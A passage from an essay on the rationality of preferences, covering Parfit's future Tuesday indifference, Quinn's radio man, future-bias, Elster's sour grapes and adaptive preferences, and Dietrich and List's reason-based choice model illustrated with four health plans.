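Suppose he also ranks gambles by their expected utility. On Sunday he would rather have certain agony on Tuesday, with a utility of 0, than a 1% chance of mild pain on Wednesday, with an expected utility of −0.01. The choice is appalling, but the preferences of anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. At any moment, his preferences are as consistent as the traveller's.

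The man's preferences do change at midnight, when Tuesday begins. On Sunday he would pay a dollar to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay much more to move it back. He could lose money this way, as the academic did, but the axioms restrict only the preferences a person has at one time.

### Parfit's argument

In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit rejects the view that we can have reasons for acting but no reasons for caring, except derivative ones. His argument about the man runs roughly like this:

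1. The man prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
2. The day of the week doesn't make a pain any less painful or any less his, so it is no reason to prefer that pain.
3. The fact that the agony will be much worse is a reason not to prefer it.
4. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
5. So his preference is irrational, although it is consistent with his other preferences and depends on no false belief.

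Parfit thinks odd likes and dislikes are not irrational. Some people hate the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar sounds. If the man enjoyed a sensation that everyone else found painful, that would not be irrational either. Parfit objects that the man chooses a sensation he will hate over one he will hate much less, based on an arbitrary line between days.

Someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires will reject the claim that the day of the week gives the man no reason for his preference. He wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and the Tuesday appointment gets him what he wants. She can add that the awfulness of the agony gives him no reason to avoid it yet, because he doesn't yet care about it. Parfit has no neutral premise that would force her to abandon this view. He relies on her finding it easier to believe that her theory is wrong than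 that the man has no reason to avoid the agony.

### The pain he will want to stop

She might not have to choose between them. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and even on her theory he will then have a reason to stop it. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2020) describes a proposal by the philosopher David Sobel that uses this fact. Under Sobel's "transfer principle", a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. The man therefore has a reason on Sunday to avoid the Tuesday operation, and that reason comes from his own desires.

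Sobel compares the principle to the rule that we should take the means to our ends. Theorists who ground reasons in desires have always accepted that this rule applies even to people who don't care about it, because it only directs existing concerns towards effective actions. He thinks his principle does the same with future concerns.

Shemmer objects that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove, namely that a person's future concerns give her reasons now. The principle also has implausible consequences. Suppose a scholar learns that she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. She sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract her. The principle would require her to start saving for it now. Sobel could reply that agony is a special case, but then he would need to explain why without saying that agony is bad whatever anyone wants.

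Shemmer himself thinks that future reasons count now only sometimes. People are often wrong about what they currently care about, so they may be justified in adopting a policy of giving weight to their future reasons. This argument could apply to a reckless young mountaineer who says he wouldn't mind spending the rest of his life in a wheelchair, since he may well be wrong about that. It applies less well to Parfit's man, who seems to know exactly what he cares about.

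### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Other theorists who ground reasons in desires think that only present desires count. One of them is Sharon Street, whose *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. She thinks he seems irrational largely because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways Street fills in his psychology.

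In one version, as in Parfit's description, his preferences change at midnight. For most of the week he arranges to suffer on Tuesday so that he can avoid some lesser pain on other days. On Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. That makes it hard to say what is wrong with his choice on Sunday. We may be reacting to something like cruelty, since he is imposing agony on someone who will object to it, and cruelty need not be irrational. But Parfit's man agrees that he, and not somebody else, will be in pain on Tuesday.

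In the other version, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Through some quirk of evolution, he still feels pain on that day each week but isn't distressed by it. His attitude to Tuesday pain is the same all week, and it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesday, when they will bother him least.

Chappell replies that Indy doesn't have the attitude Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded his pain. So he may be responding to how the pain feels, and it isn't strange to prefer pains that don't make you suffer.

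Chappell therefore proposes a third version. This man has the same psychology all week, and his indifference is to Tuesdays as such. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, pain on a Tuesday feels as terrible to him as on any other day. Chappell offers him two options:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday.
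- On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering. But he then loses the excuse that made him seem reasonable, because the machine will make sure that he suffers.

I think Chappell is right that Indy's calm changes the example, and the machine shows this well. But he gives no new argument that the third man is irrational. He says only that the man seems as irrational as ever, and someone who doesn't share that intuition can still say that the man is very unusual but knows what he wants. However, that person can no longer make him look more reasonable by adding details about how his Tuesdays feel.

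### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, who also devised the thought experiment about the device that gives electric shocks, described a man who turns on every radio he sees that is off. The man is in a state that disposes him to do this, but he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he isn't trying to avoid silence. Quinn could not see how this state gave the man even a weak reason to turn on radios.

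Parfit's man is supposed to show that a consistent preference can go against reason. Quinn's example concerns a more basic assumption, that a preference by itself gives someone a reason to satisfy it. According to *Good Things*, in the London Review of Books, Quinn argues that a reason has to justify an action as well as cause it. The urge causes Quinn's man to reach for the dial. The thought that reaching for it would be good in some way could justify doing so, but he has no such thought.

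This directly challenges desire-based accounts of reasons. Someone could accept Quinn's verdict and still hold that rationality requires only consistency, as long as she doesn't claim that preferences give people reasons. But she would find it harder to explain why it matters whether people get what they prefer. If the radio man had circular preferences among brands of radio, a dealer could trade him from one brand to the next until he was back at the first, and it isn't obvious that he would lose anything worth having.

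Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, answer that Quinn hasn't told us enough about the man. If his arm just shoots out whenever he passes a radio, like a blink, then he has no desire to turn on radios, and no one claims that reflexes give people reasons. If he thinks about radios, looks for them, plans how to reach them and complains when someone gets in his way, then he does have a desire, though an odd one. He may deny it, but ex-smokers also deny wanting a cigarette when they mean that they disapprove of their craving.

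T. M. Scanlon used the radio man to argue that a desire involves seeing something as a reason. Copp and Sobel point out that a small child can want a cuddle without any idea of a reason. They also imagine a radio man who has the thoughts the original lacked, so that it keeps occurring to him that it would be nice if all the radios were on. He might still insist that he doesn't want to turn them on, and ask a doctor to get rid of the thought.

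They make a good case that someone can want a thing without seeing anything good in it. But Quinn also asked whether wanting something gives a person a reason to do it, and that question applies equally to the man who plans his week around radios and the man whose arm shoots out.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with Quinn that his radio man has no reason to turn on radios, but they think this is because he doesn't *feel* anything about it. If he felt attracted to turning them on for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it, even if he didn't believe it was good. Their argument relies on the principle that a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. When the radio man reflects, he finds nothing that counts in favour of turning on radios, whereas someone who felt drawn to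 doing so would find that attraction, which presents the act in a favourable light.

Smithies and Weiss accept that even a yen to drink a can of paint gives someone a reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick is normally a much stronger reason not to. They are discussing what is rational given limited information, which may differ from what would be best. Chang also argues, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action*, that "feeling like it" can be a reason. She holds a hybrid view, on which some reasons come from wanting a thing and others from what is good about it.

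These replies defend many ordinary whims, but they don't settle the case of Parfit's man. The radio man has a motive without any feeling behind it, whereas Parfit's man lacks a feeling that almost everyone would have. If reasons came only from a person's present feelings of attraction and aversion, he would have no reason on Sunday to avoid agony on Tuesday. On a hybrid view like Chang's, the badness of the agony could give him a reason to avoid it whatever he feels.

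### Preferences about time that most people share

Many people have milder attitudes of the same kind. Someone with a bias towards the near cares more about the near future than the distant future, and may put off an ordeal even though she knows the delay will make it worse. In the interview with Cogito, Parfit said that future Tuesday indifference is like this bias except that it is "more obviously arbitrary". He also imagined an attitude between the two, held by a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven.

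People's choices don't always show whether they have a bias towards the near. Parfit (1984) considers someone who can have a painful treatment now or wait a year, when it will be half as painful. He cares half as much about pain a year away, so the later treatment matters to him only a quarter as much. Yet he may still choose to have it now, because he dreads waiting a year.

A bias towards the future is harder to criticise. Suppose you wake up in hospital with no memory of yesterday. The nurse knows only that you either had four hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most people hope that they have already had the longer operation, although it would mean more pain in their lives. *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* reports that experiments have confirmed that people generally prefer to have bad experiences behind them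 and good ones ahead. As its title indicates, this preference probably doesn't come from a belief that time really passes.

Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, says that some people even think there would be something wrong with a person who didn't prefer pains to be in the past rather than the future. But this preference, like indifference to future Tuesdays, makes the badness of a pain depend on when it happens, and it draws a sharp line at the present moment. So drawing a sharp line can't be what is wrong with caring about every day except Tuesday. Parfit has to say that being on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about a pain, and then either say the same about being in the past or explain the difference.

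Our inability to change the past does not seem to explain the difference, because a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon can't do anything about that either, and he will still be relieved when it is over. Parfit was inclined to accept that we should care equally about past and future pain. He suspected that the passage of time is a myth, which would support this view, and he doubted that the bias would be justified even if time did pass.

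Dougherty reports several further objections from the philosopher David Brink. People are biased towards the future about pleasure and pain, but Brink might prefer a small disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past. People also don't seem to have this bias about the pains of others who are far away. And a future pain may seem worse partly because anticipating it is painful.

Dougherty adds an argument based on how people trade pleasures and pains for other things. Victoria can spend an hour on Saturday sunbathing or mowing the lawn. A tidy lawn is worth 15 units of utility to her, the pleasure of sunbathing is worth 10, and the discomfort of mowing is worth -10. She cares only a fifth as much about a pleasure or pain once it is past, but she values a tidy lawn just as much before and after.

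| | Before the hour | After the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbathing | 10 | 2 |
| Mowing | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 2 = 13 |

She chooses to sunbathe, and an hour later she wishes she had mowed the lawn, though she has learned nothing new about either. In another example, she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing rubbish from a riverbank would be a fair contribution. After five hours, she thinks that those hours now count for no more than one future hour, so by her own standard she has hardly started.

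Dougherty thinks these changes of mind are irrational, but he admits that he has met readers who disagree. He also accepts that someone may reasonably be more confident that it is rational to be glad an operation is over than she is of any premise in an argument against that view. He hopes that several such arguments together will reduce her confidence. We don't need a series of arguments to conclude that Parfit's man is irrational, since hardly anyone thinks he is rational to begin with.

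### Is arbitrariness a kind of inconsistency?

A defender of the consistency view might try to agree with Parfit that the man is irrational without accepting Parfit's claims about reasons. She could say that consistency means treating like cases alike, and that the man treats two similar pains very differently.

The man's preferences contradict each other if we describe his options without the day. He prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday. Without the days, he prefers agony to mild pain and also mild pain to agony. But the day matters to him, so to leave it out we would need Broome's principle that outcomes differ only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. The man treats all future Tuesdays alike, but whether a Tuesday and a Wednesday are also alike depends on what is a good reason for caring about one more than the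 other.

She might instead require a person's preferences to stay the same over time. Parfit's original man would violate this requirement, because he changes his mind every Monday at midnight. But so would Victoria, and anyone who is glad that an operation is over. The man in Chappell's third version would meet it, because his attitude to Tuesdays never changes. He seems at least as irrational as Parfit's man, so instability can't be the whole problem.

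We might do better to ask him why he minds pain on a Wednesday. If he says, as most people would, that he minds it because of how it feels, we can point out that pain on a Tuesday will feel the same, which gives him a reason of his own to change his mind. Many people who put off the dentist could be corrected in this way. But he might answer that he minds how pain feels only when it isn't on a future Tuesday, and then he would have no inconsistency to correct. Someone who holds a procedural view could look into where this attitude came from, but if it survived full reflection and had an innocent history, it would pass her test too.

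A similar problem arises for beliefs. A man could believe that bread will nourish him on every day except the Tuesdays after next Christmas. His beliefs might be consistent with each other and with his past experience of bread. We would still call him unreasonable, because nothing he knows about bread or Tuesdays supports the exception. Few philosophers think consistency is enough to make beliefs reasonable, so anyone who thinks it is enough to make preferences rational has to explain why preferences are different. Hume's explanation was that beliefs represent the world and passions don't. If Hume was right, the man will learn that his belief was false when he eats bread on one of those Tuesdays, whereas the man in the operating theatre will learn only that his preferences have changed.

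## The fox and the grapes: preferences judged by how they were formed

The man who ignores future Tuesdays has an odd preference, however he formed it. Nobody would find it odd that a fox doesn't want grapes, but the fox in Aesop's fable stops wanting them for a suspicious reason. He is hungry and sees a bunch hanging from a vine, but when he can't reach it, he declares the grapes sour and leaves.

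The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this fox a standard problem for theories of rationality. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) called a preference "adaptive" if it has adjusted in this way to what the agent can get. On the procedural view, a rational preference must come from a suitable process or be able to survive one, so a defender of that view would look for the fault in the preference's history.

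### What the fox gains by giving up

In the fable, the fox has a false belief about the grapes, and every view of rationality allows us to criticise that. But in a preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fox could have lost his desire without making any mistake. So let us suppose that he knows the grapes are ripe and sweet, and has simply gone off them. Suppose also that he can easily catch a mouse. His utilities might then be:

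| | Grapes | Mouse | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he tries to reach the grapes | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After he gives up | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If he ranks gambles by expected utility, his preferences satisfy all the axioms both before and after. At first he could get only his second choice, and now he can get his first. (The numbers don't show that he is happier, since each row has its own zero point and unit.)

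The fox's new preference may also last as long as the grapes stay out of reach. Adaptive preferences can reverse when circumstances change. In one of Elster's examples, people prefer the city while they live there and the country once they have moved. But a dealer could not make money by charging such a person to move, because she always prefers to stay where she is. He could repeatedly charge someone who always preferred the other place. Adaptation therefore protects the fox from the kind of loss the academic suffered.

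Part of Elster's complaint is about welfare. In the book's title chapter, *Sour grapes*, he asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what people think they can have. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. If wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Holton adds that the fox would have been better off if we had given him the grapes. That is plausible, but someone can be worse off without being irrational.

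Elster also thought the fox had become less rational. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) describes Elster's distinction between a "thin" theory of rationality, which works with preferences and available options as economists do, and a "broad" one, which covers whether beliefs and preferences are themselves rational. On the broad theory, beliefs should rest on evidence and desires should be autonomous.

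Elster never found a definition of autonomy that satisfied him, so he settled for calling a desire autonomous if none of the mechanisms on his list of irrational ones had shaped it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. If autonomy is just the absence of the listed mechanisms, Elster can't explain why the fox's mechanism belongs on the list by saying that it undermines autonomy.

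### Adjusting on purpose

A Stoic who couldn't reach the grapes might also stop wanting them, but she would do it on purpose. Elster calls this "character planning" and has no objection to it, though he later thought he had exaggerated how far people can choose their own characters. In the fox, by contrast, a drive works "behind his back" to bring his desires into line with his situation.

Elster noticed that someone who plans her character can match her wants to her possibilities, usually by learning to value what she has. He also noticed that adaptation more often makes people think less of what they can't have, and that it tends to go too far. Colburn doubts that Elster meant these tendencies as a definition.

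The fault also can't simply be that the process is unconscious. As Colburn says, people don't normally decide to become hungry or sleepy, and a standard that ruled out those desires would rule out most of what anybody wants.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't, an explanation that a consistency theorist could welcome. In Colburn's summary, the person with sour grapes changes her ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable, whereas the planner can also change her reasons for the ranking. If a fox still loves sweet fruit, knows that these grapes are sweet, and has nothing else against them, disliking this one bunch doesn't fit with his other attitudes.

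This explains many real cases. A man who fails to get a job often finds faults in it that never bothered him in the jobs he did get. But the explanation doesn't cover a fox who has lost his taste for sweet fruit altogether. His preferences are consistent at every level, but he still lost the taste because he couldn't reach the grapes.

A reasons theorist can also distinguish the fox from the Stoic by whether the discomfort of wanting the grapes changes their opinion of them. Longing for something unobtainable is unpleasant and achieves nothing, which is a good reason to try to stop longing for it but no reason to think it is worse. The Stoic can say that the grapes look delicious and that she has trained herself not to mind going without them. The fox's discomfort has lowered his opinion of the grapes, though that discomfort has nothing to do with what they are like.

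### People who accept deprivation

The fable matters to political philosophers because people may adapt to much worse deprivations than the fox's. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, recounts a survey that Amartya Sen has used to make this point. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6% described their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of the widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be worse off in health and nutrition.

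Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation distorts any welfare measure based on how dissatisfied people are. The survey is less direct evidence about preferences, because a widow could misjudge her health and still strongly want to be healthy. In that case she would need information about her health rather than different desires.

Nussbaum's examples come from women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and refused to promote them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't complain about any of this and, according to Nussbaum, didn't regard it as wrong. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert village in Andhra Pradesh that had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they hadn't thought of themselves as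 malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor.

Most of these women had never known any other life, or had learned from childhood that other lives were not for them. Unlike the fox, they had not given up something they once wanted. Sen counts this lifelong habituation as adaptation, but Elster's narrower definition excludes it.

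Observers can also easily mistake resignation for a changed preference. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the abuse was bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Presumably she would have preferred a marriage without it. Even Jayamma may have kept silent about her wages only because she saw no point in complaining about something she couldn't change, which would be a sensible judgement about means.

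Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too much. Children want to fly like birds, and she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people drop such wishes without deliberate planning when they see they can't fulfil them, and are probably better off. These cases seem to have the same structure as the fable. Nussbaum says that to explain why Jayamma's acceptance is regrettable and the would-be opera singer's isn't, we need a theory of which goods people have a right to expect, and the history of a preference doesn't supply one.

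She is asking which preferences should guide a country's basic political principles, and we could answer that without deciding who is irrational. A government could have a duty to provide clean water to people who didn't want it, even if not wanting it was a rational way for them to cope.

### What would survive reflection

Defenders of the procedural view have described the right process in several ways. The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the available facts, without being influenced by prestige, reward, evaluative language or artificially induced relaxation. On his account, a desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it.

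Brandt based the test on a theory of how people acquire desires. In the abstract of an essay in Fehige and Wessels's edited volume, he explains that people come to want a kind of event after experiencing it alongside pleasant ones. They can therefore acquire a desire from an abnormal case, a passing mood or a teacher's suggestion. Such a desire should weaken once they see the facts clearly.

The fox who thinks the grapes are sour only has to learn that they are sweet, but the fox who has gone off them must picture the taste repeatedly. If he enjoyed grapes in the past, this may well revive his desire, and Brandt would then say that losing it was irrational. But the fox could also repeatedly picture himself jumping and missing until he no longer wanted grapes. To conclude that losing the desire was irrational, Brandt has to say that the relevant facts are about what eating the grapes would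 be like, not whether the fox can get them. That restriction is sensible, but it could also imply that the retired opera singer was irrational to lose her ambition, if vividly imagining applause on enough evenings would revive it.

Nussbaum doubts that Brandt's method is as free of values as he claimed. Brandt thought it would remove an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people get that aversion from their culture rather than from experience. She replies that a child might also need a culture to teach it to hate cruelty or care about justice, so a process that removed every attitude learned this way would remove too much.

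Another of Brandt's examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor in the Depression and still buys second-hand clothes and eats stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt expected the man's "exaggerated" desire for money to shrink once he understood its origin. Nussbaum asks how we can know that the desire is exaggerated without a theory of how much money is worth wanting. Brandt could answer that a desire is exaggerated if it shrinks when the person understands its origin. But then he has to accept that the man is rational if he fully understands the origin of his desire and wants money as much as before.

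David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational choice, used a different test. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), he holds that rational choice depends on "considered" preferences, which rest on adequate experience and reflection. They also have two sides, one shown in what a person does and the other in the attitude she expresses. His example of a mismatch is Karen, who says she prefers reading philosophy to watching television but watches television night after night with her books closed beside her. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gauthier thinks there is no answer to what rationality requires of her. The reviewer would conclude from what she does that she prefers television.

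The fox has no such mismatch, since he says he doesn't want the grapes and walks away. It is harder to decide whether his preference rests on adequate experience. He knows what he is turning down if he has eaten plenty of grapes before, but if he hasn't, he can't find out, because the grapes he stopped wanting are out of his reach.

The women in Andhra Pradesh are a clearer case. Before the government programme, they knew no other way to live. After it, they washed more often and kept flies off their food, and Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back. Their new preference has the better claim to be a considered one. A critic could reply that they have merely adapted to their new habits, as they once did to the old ones. Elster suggests we can tell the difference because preferences people form by learning tend not to reverse when their circumstances do. If the programme ended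 and the women still wanted to live as it had taught them, that would be evidence that they had learned something from it.

### Whether the preference is the agent's own

Other philosophers test whether a preference is autonomous. Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer). A fox who is glad to be rid of his craving would pass this test.

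Marilyn Friedman's example shows why passing the test may not be enough. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but wishes just as strongly that she had no such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account, she should side with the wish. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her desire not to wash the dishes and revised the wish. Colburn adds that the wish could itself be an adaptive preference, formed because her society offered so little to independent women.

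Colburn therefore adds an independence condition. A person lacks independence if the explanation for her preference is "covert", meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience then wants ice cream. Someone who learns about the trick may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see her desire as an alien craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer fully explain what she sincerely prefers.

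Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert works well for the fox in the fable, who couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he realised that he believed it only because they were out of reach. It works less well for a fox who has merely lost interest in the grapes. He could accurately say, "I lost interest when I saw that I couldn't have them", and remain uninterested. Many people talk like this about careers they never had. Colburn would have to say that these people aren't examples of adaptation, or that their preferences now have some other explanation.

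He also warns against equating autonomy with rationality. Someone can accept that a cinema's tricks make a preference less autonomous without concluding that it is irrational. The consistency view allows this position too.

### Why the process should matter

Two foxes could have exactly the same preferences even if one never liked grapes and the other stopped wanting them when he couldn't reach them. A consistency theorist will doubt that either fox is less rational than the other, since they would make the same choices for the rest of their lives. People don't choose most of the causes of their preferences. For example, they often like the food their parents happened to cook, and nobody calls them irrational for it.

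The usual reply is that how a belief was formed matters, so how a preference was formed can matter too. Two people may both correctly believe that a bridge is safe, but if one has inspected it and the other only hopes it is safe, the second has no good grounds for his belief. But we care how people form beliefs because some methods make them more likely to reach the truth. If preferences are similar, some ways of forming them must also make people more likely to get something right, and it is hard to say what that could be except what there is reason to prefer.

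This is also the reasons theorist's challenge to the procedural view. In the essays on Gauthier discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Arthur Ripstein argues that we can't specify ideal conditions for choosing without first knowing what a person has reason to choose. For instance, we can't tell whether she should be calm or feel some fear just by describing those states. Robert Brandom, in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express*, distinguishes what causes a choice from what justifies it. An inclination that survives reflection can still cause choices, but we need to explain how surviving reflection makes it a reason.

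Nussbaum describes a women's organisation in India that showed its members videos of women like themselves working as film-makers and health workers. The viewers became more confident that they could learn to do such work too. We naturally think this improved their preferences, but women can also learn from videos to stay indoors or to expect violence. Nussbaum doubts that we could use a purely formal rule to identify which videos helped women to see clearly, because we rely on the idea that self-respect is good for them.

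The reviewer disagrees with Ripstein. He thinks we can compare the results of choosing in different conditions by how well they cohere, without appealing to independent reasons. He says people try to improve their desires by finding out where those desires came from and what acting on them would lead to, and then checking that they don't interfere with more important ones, not by consulting a list of objective goods.

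That describes much ordinary deliberation fairly well, but the coherent fanatic is a problem for it. Suppose a man would sacrifice his health, his friends and his children's happiness to keep his sect pure. He has no false beliefs, he has pictured the suffering in detail, and purity matters more to him than anything it interferes with. Brandt and Gauthier give us no grounds for calling him irrational if his preference survives the process, and neither does the reviewer's standard of coherence.

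According to Nussbaum, the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's "true preferences" as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from social decisions, even if they met this definition. He did so on moral grounds, so he didn't have to call malicious people irrational. But he evidently didn't expect reflection alone to get rid of malice.

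A procedural theorist can accept the fanatic as rational and still explain why reflection matters. If the fox would want the grapes again after remembering how they taste, his present preference is open to an objection that he himself would recognise. This objection doesn't depend on whether grapes are objectively worth wanting. The explanation is weaker for someone who doesn't care what he would want after reflection. If he is irrational not to care, something other than his own preferences must make him so.

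### A defence of adapting

The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks critics have dismissed many adaptive preferences too quickly. He argues that they are often fully rational and worth pursuing, and that we can pick out the bad ones by asking whether the person who holds them would endorse them on reflection. If she would, the fact that she formed them in response to her options doesn't count against them. He points out that preferences in general are sensitive to past choices and circumstances, so it would be strange to treat adaptation as suspect from the start.

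Bruckner also denies that someone who sets very low aspirations to avoid frustration must be wasting her life just because her talents would have allowed more. La Fontaine seems to have sympathized somewhat with this view. He ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox didn't do better to dismiss the grapes than to complain.

Bruckner's view then depends on what counts as reflection. He admits that not all reflection is enough, since a person could reflect on her circular preferences and approve of them. Requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, because hardly anyone could have it. He leaves the right standard for further work.

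The choice of standard makes a large difference to how we judge Jayamma. If asked at the kiln, she might have endorsed her acceptance of earning less than the men, particularly if she thought nothing would change, but she might not have endorsed it after meeting women who had won equal pay. A defender of Bruckner can say that she was rational at the kiln and that the injustice lay in her wages, not in her preferences. This avoids insulting a poor woman by calling her mind defective because she has found a way to live with what she has.

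It becomes less convincing if her preference stays the same after her situation improves. Suppose a storm brings down the vine and leaves the grapes at the fox's feet. Not wanting them no longer spares him any frustration. If he still walks past, and would have enjoyed them as much as ever, his old adaptation now makes him miss a meal. His preferences may still pass every test of consistency. A reasons theorist would say that he had good reason to stop longing for the grapes while they were out of reach, but has good reason to eat them now.

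## A choice of health plans: a formal model in which preferences depend on reasons

When the fox walks past the fallen grapes, he still knows that they are sweet, but their sweetness no longer motivates him. A standard decision theorist can give one ranking of his preferences from before he gave up and another from afterwards, but she can't explain the change. Her theory allows only derived preferences to change, in response to new information, and he has learned nothing new about how grapes taste.

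In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) developed a model that can describe such changes. In their model, even fundamental preferences depend on the reasons that motivate a person and may change when those reasons do.

### Reasons, rankings and two axioms

The model begins with a set of alternatives, such as possible outcomes or policies, only one of which can come about. A reason is a proposition that is true of some alternatives and false of others. For example, "the dish is poisonous" is true of only some dinners. A reason is *motivating* for someone if it may affect her preferences about the alternatives it is true of, and it can count for or against them.

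Let M be the set of reasons that motivate her at a given time. M can change, so the model gives her a whole family of rankings, one for each set of reasons that could motivate her. Write x ≽ᴹ y for "when M motivates her, she finds x at least as good as y", and x ~ᴹ y if she is indifferent. Write M(x) for the reasons in M that are true of x. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and two axioms connect the rankings with the reasons:

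- Axiom 1: if the same motivating reasons are true of two alternatives, she is indifferent between them. In symbols, if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ᴹ y.
- Axiom 2: if more reasons start to motivate her, but none of the new ones is true of either alternative, her preference between the two stays the same. In symbols, if N contains M, and no reason that is in N but not in M is true of x or y, then x ≽ᴹ y if and only if x ≽ᴺ y.

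Under Axiom 2, someone who starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux shouldn't change her mind about two restaurants that serve no wine. Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample in which a man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. Once he starts thinking about Bordeaux, he becomes more discerning about food and prefers the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List reply that a second reason must have begun to motivate him too, "the food is sophisticated", which is true of one of the restaurants.

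That is plausible, but if we may add an unnoticed reason whenever somebody seems to violate the axiom, no evidence can count against it. Maurice's defenders had the same freedom when they redescribed his holidays. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2013), Dietrich and List answer that the model makes testable predictions once we add a hypothesis about which reasons can motivate the person, when they do, or how she weighs them. For example, if at most three reasons can motivate her at once, none of her rankings can have more than 2³ = 8 levels, because she must be indifferent between alternatives with the same motivating reasons.

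The main result, Theorem 1, is that a person satisfies both axioms if and only if a single "weighing relation" over combinations of reasons generates all her rankings. If ≥ means "weighs at least as much as", then for every M,

x ≽ᴹ y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

So she finds x at least as good as y exactly when the motivating reasons true of x weigh at least as much as those true of y.

The proof has to show that she never weighs the same two combinations differently on two occasions. Suppose she compares x with y when M motivates her, and v with w when N does. Suppose also that the motivating reasons true of x are the same as those true of v, and likewise for y and w. Now consider only the reasons that M and N share.

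1. Going from M to the shared reasons removes only reasons that are false of both x and y, so by Axiom 2 her preference between x and y stays the same.
2. For the same reason, going from N to the shared reasons doesn't change her preference between v and w.
3. When only the shared reasons motivate her, she is indifferent between x and v, and between y and w, by Axiom 1. So she must rank x and y in the same way as v and w.

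The proof assumes that if M and N could each motivate her, the reasons they share could motivate her by themselves.

### Four health plans

Dietrich and List illustrate the theorem with a choice about health care. There are two possible reasons: A, "health care is available to everyone", and C, "health care is cheap for me". There are four alternatives:

- Plan 1 is available to everyone and cheap for her.
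- Plan 2 is available to everyone but expensive for her.
- Plan 3 is cheap for her but not available to everyone.
- Plan 4 is neither.

She ranks A and C together above A alone, A alone above C alone, and C alone above no reason: {A, C} > {A} > {C} > ∅. To find her ranking of the plans for any M, we list the motivating reasons true of each plan and compare the lists.

| What motivates her | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Ranking |
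|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, C | A | C | none | 1 > 2 > 3 > 4 |
| A only | A | A | none | none | 1 ~ 2 > 3 ~ 4 |
| C only | C | none | C | none | 1 ~ 3 > 2 ~ 4 |
| Neither | none | none | none | none | 1 ~ 2 ~ 3 ~ 4 |

When both reasons motivate her, she prefers Plan 2 to Plan 3, because she gives more weight to everyone's access than to her own costs. If everyone's access (A) stops motivating her, Plan 2 no longer has any feature that motivates her, so she prefers Plan 3. She still knows which plan covers everyone, and if both reasons motivated her again, she would weigh them as before.

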